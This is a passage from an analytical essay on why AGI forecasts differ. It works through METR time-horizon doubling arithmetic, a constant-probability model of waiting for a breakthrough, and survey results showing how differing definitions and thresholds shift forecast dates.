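
The surveys mix differences in wording with differences between people. A calculation can isolate the effect of the threshold by holding the rate of progress fixed. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This is the model's 50 percent time horizon. If time horizons double every T months, raising the requirement from H₁ to H₂ delays the date by

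delay = T × log₂(H₂/H₁)

A year's work is 12 times as much as a month's, which is about 3.6 doublings. With a doubling every 4 months, close to several recent estimates, requiring a year's work instead of a month's makes the forecast date about 14 months later. With a doubling every 7 months, the older estimate, the date is 25 months later.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made a change of this kind in 2026, when he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year. If time horizons double every 4 months, this brings the forecast date forward by about 6 months. He changed his mind about which score on METR's tasks would correspond to an automated coder, but kept the same definition of one. Any forecast based on a stand-in measure can move for this reason.

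The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and about three hours at 80 percent. The first horizon is at least 5.3 times the second, a difference of at least 2.4 doublings, so requiring 80 percent success rather than 50 delays the date by 9 months or more at the faster doubling rate and about 17 months at the slower one.

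The next table starts from Mythos Preview and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Required task | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| One year | 50% | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| Three years | 50% | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| One month | 80% | early 2028 | summer 2029 |
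| One year | 80% | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| Three years | 80% | late 2029 | summer 2032 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by about two and a half years with the faster doubling, from spring 2027 to late 2029, and by almost four and a half years with the slower one. The date also depends on the starting point. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that the 7-month trend would bring month-long projects by the end of the decade. Starting from Mythos Preview's horizon, the same doubling time brings them in early 2028, because models had improved faster than the 7-month trend in the meantime.

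These dates depend on several assumptions. METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than 16 hours, and the first row of the table requires more than three doublings beyond that. The ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons might change. The doubling time might also grow as training budgets reach their limits, or shrink as AI takes over more of AI research. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 4 months, going from a month's work to a year's would take only about 9 months. Every finite threshold would then be reached by the middle of 2029, and the choice of threshold would hardly affect the forecast date.

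The largest assumption is that software tasks are representative of work in general. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that programming suits AI because developers can easily check the results, and that real jobs rarely divide into separate tasks with clear instructions. A long programming task may also not test whether AI can learn on the job. The table shows how much the choice of threshold moves the forecast date on one trend, but it provides little evidence about when AI will be able to do a particular job.

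Even so, the formula shows roughly how much of a gap between forecasts a difference in definition can explain. At the slower rate, the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey equals 118 doublings, so automating every occupation would have to require tasks about 10³⁵ times longer than those in "every task", which is absurd. The respondents must have had different abilities in mind, expected progress to stop for decades, or given inconsistent answers. If two forecasters both accept the trend and both mean work done on a computer, even a large difference in their definitions of AGI accounts for only a few years, so a gap of decades must have another cause.

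### Waiting for a discovery

People who expect a jump may think that the trend in time horizons says little about AGI, because existing methods will stall before they reach it. Suppose AGI requires one discovery, and the chance of making it is 10 percent every year. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is 0.9^t, so the median wait is

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

That falls in the spring of 2033, counting from October 2026. The discovery has a 10 percent chance of coming within one year, a 41 percent chance within five and a 65 percent chance within ten.

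This date is close to the Metaculus median for the first general system, but someone who reaches it this way expects a different future from someone who extrapolates a trend. A trend forecaster can check in 2030 whether AI is on course for 2033. If the chance of a discovery is constant, nothing that happens beforehand makes it look closer. If nobody has made the discovery by October 2030, the median wait is still 6.6 years, and the date moves to 2037. Someone waiting for a discovery also has to take next year more seriously, because it has the same 10 percent chance as any other year. A single date therefore leaves out most of what a planner would want to know, and the forecaster should also give the chances for several different years.

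The model weakens a common criticism of AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe, on what they note is limited evidence, a "moving horizon" bias in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. But a forecaster who believed AGI had a constant yearly chance of between 2.7 and 4.5 percent would give that answer every year without making a mistake. AI researchers as a group do not seem to reason this way. Their median forecast for machines that are better than people at every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024, which suggests they think progress with existing methods brings AGI closer.

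The yearly chance of AGI arriving may not stay constant. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that computing power probably can't keep growing at its present rate past 2030, because data centres costing around $1 trillion are near the limit of what the American economy could support. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, she expects the yearly chance to fall. If the chance is 10 percent a year for four years and 3 percent after that, the median wait is about 13 years, almost double the wait at a constant 10 percent, even though the first four years are the same. Long-range forecasts are therefore sensitive to guesses about the 2030s that nobody can test yet.

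A jump would also change how much the definition matters. On a steady trend, a system that can do a month's work exists more than a year before one that can do a year's work. If a discovery carried a system past both thresholds at once, both definitions would give the same date. Many people combine these views. They might expect existing methods to pass the tests for a weakly general system by 2028, but think a system able to learn any job needs a new idea. If they choose the stronger definition, they can't get a date by extending the trend, because they don't know how long the new idea will take.

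Someone can believe that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and still expect it soon. A reader commenting on a post by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would reach AGI, and takes this to imply later dates. That follows only if the discovery is far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. In it, 52.4 percent thought that AGI required a fundamental discovery, but 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If all 103 answered both questions, at least 19 gave both answers, so either they expect the discovery soon or some of them were inconsistent. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe.

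### The same question with different answers

Researchers can test whether people disagree about AI or only about words by asking different groups the same fairly specific question. Anthropic did this with its own employees and the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Any slight difference in the discoveries they picture could hardly explain a 52-point gap, so the two groups disagree about what AI will be able to do. The result does not establish which group is right. The employees see new models earlier, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and to gain financially from it.

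Another question in the same survey looks similar but measures something different, because each group answered about its own jobs. Over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. A programmer and a roofer could give these different answers even if they agreed completely about the future of AI. Sacher and colleagues also found that the two groups link AI's effect on their own job to wider unemployment in much the same way. They disagree far more about how capable AI will become than about what would follow from that capability.

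Experts also disagree when the question is worded precisely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. A better definition of AGI would not resolve this disagreement. The review concludes that unclear definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

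Some apparent disagreements disappear once each person says which event they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive after they began to adopt electricity. AI could spread faster, though, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

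Forecasts by the heads of AI companies are especially hard to compare because each uses a different term for what he is predicting. In statements Hastings-Woodhouse collected in 2025, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years and Dario Amodei expected "very powerful capabilities" in two to three. Sam Altman thought superintelligence might come within "thousands of days", which could mean three years or more than ten. It is unclear from the quotations whether Amodei expected faster progress than Hassabis or had set a lower threshold.

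### From a weak AGI to the effects of a strong one

Changing the definition partway through an argument is a more serious mistake than choosing a vague one. Someone might reason that AGI will probably exist by 2028 and that AGI can do every job better and more cheaply than a person, so machines will be able to do every job by 2028. The date comes from Metaculus's question about a weakly general system, which has to pass some exams and play a video game. The claim about jobs is true only of something like full automation of labor, which the AI Impacts respondents put at 2098. Each premise may be reasonable under its own definition, but the conclusion does not follow.

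Even careful writers can attach a forecast to the wrong definition. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–2013 survey of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The typical answer gave even odds of reaching it by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts later used the same name for machines that are better and cheaper than people at every task. When Sarma and colleagues discuss how wording affected the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they pair its answer of 2047 with the older, weaker definition. A reader would conclude that researchers expected machines to match typical workers in most professions by 2047, when the respondents gave that date for the much harder standard in the later definition.

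The Cybernews poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not been trained for. Playtech reports that 22.3 percent of the researchers polled thought such a system already existed. If they are right, this weak form of AGI has arrived without causing mass unemployment. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment from AGI must then mean a stronger form, which needs its own forecast.

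A weak AGI could lead quickly to a strong one. An automated coder would be narrow, but if it sped up AI research enough, the wider abilities might follow within a year or two. The AI Futures Project openly makes this argument, which is legitimate but depends on a separate, disputable claim about how much faster research would go. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, cites a study which found that the most important improvements in algorithms needed large increases in computing power to develop and test. Automated researchers could not avoid the need for that computing power simply by thinking faster.

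The opposite mistake is to take a late date for a strong AGI as evidence that nothing important will happen before then. A government that read only the 2098 date might put off its preparations for decades, although dangerous abilities may come well before AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises from 2024 in which participants acted out policy responses to AGI. The participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.
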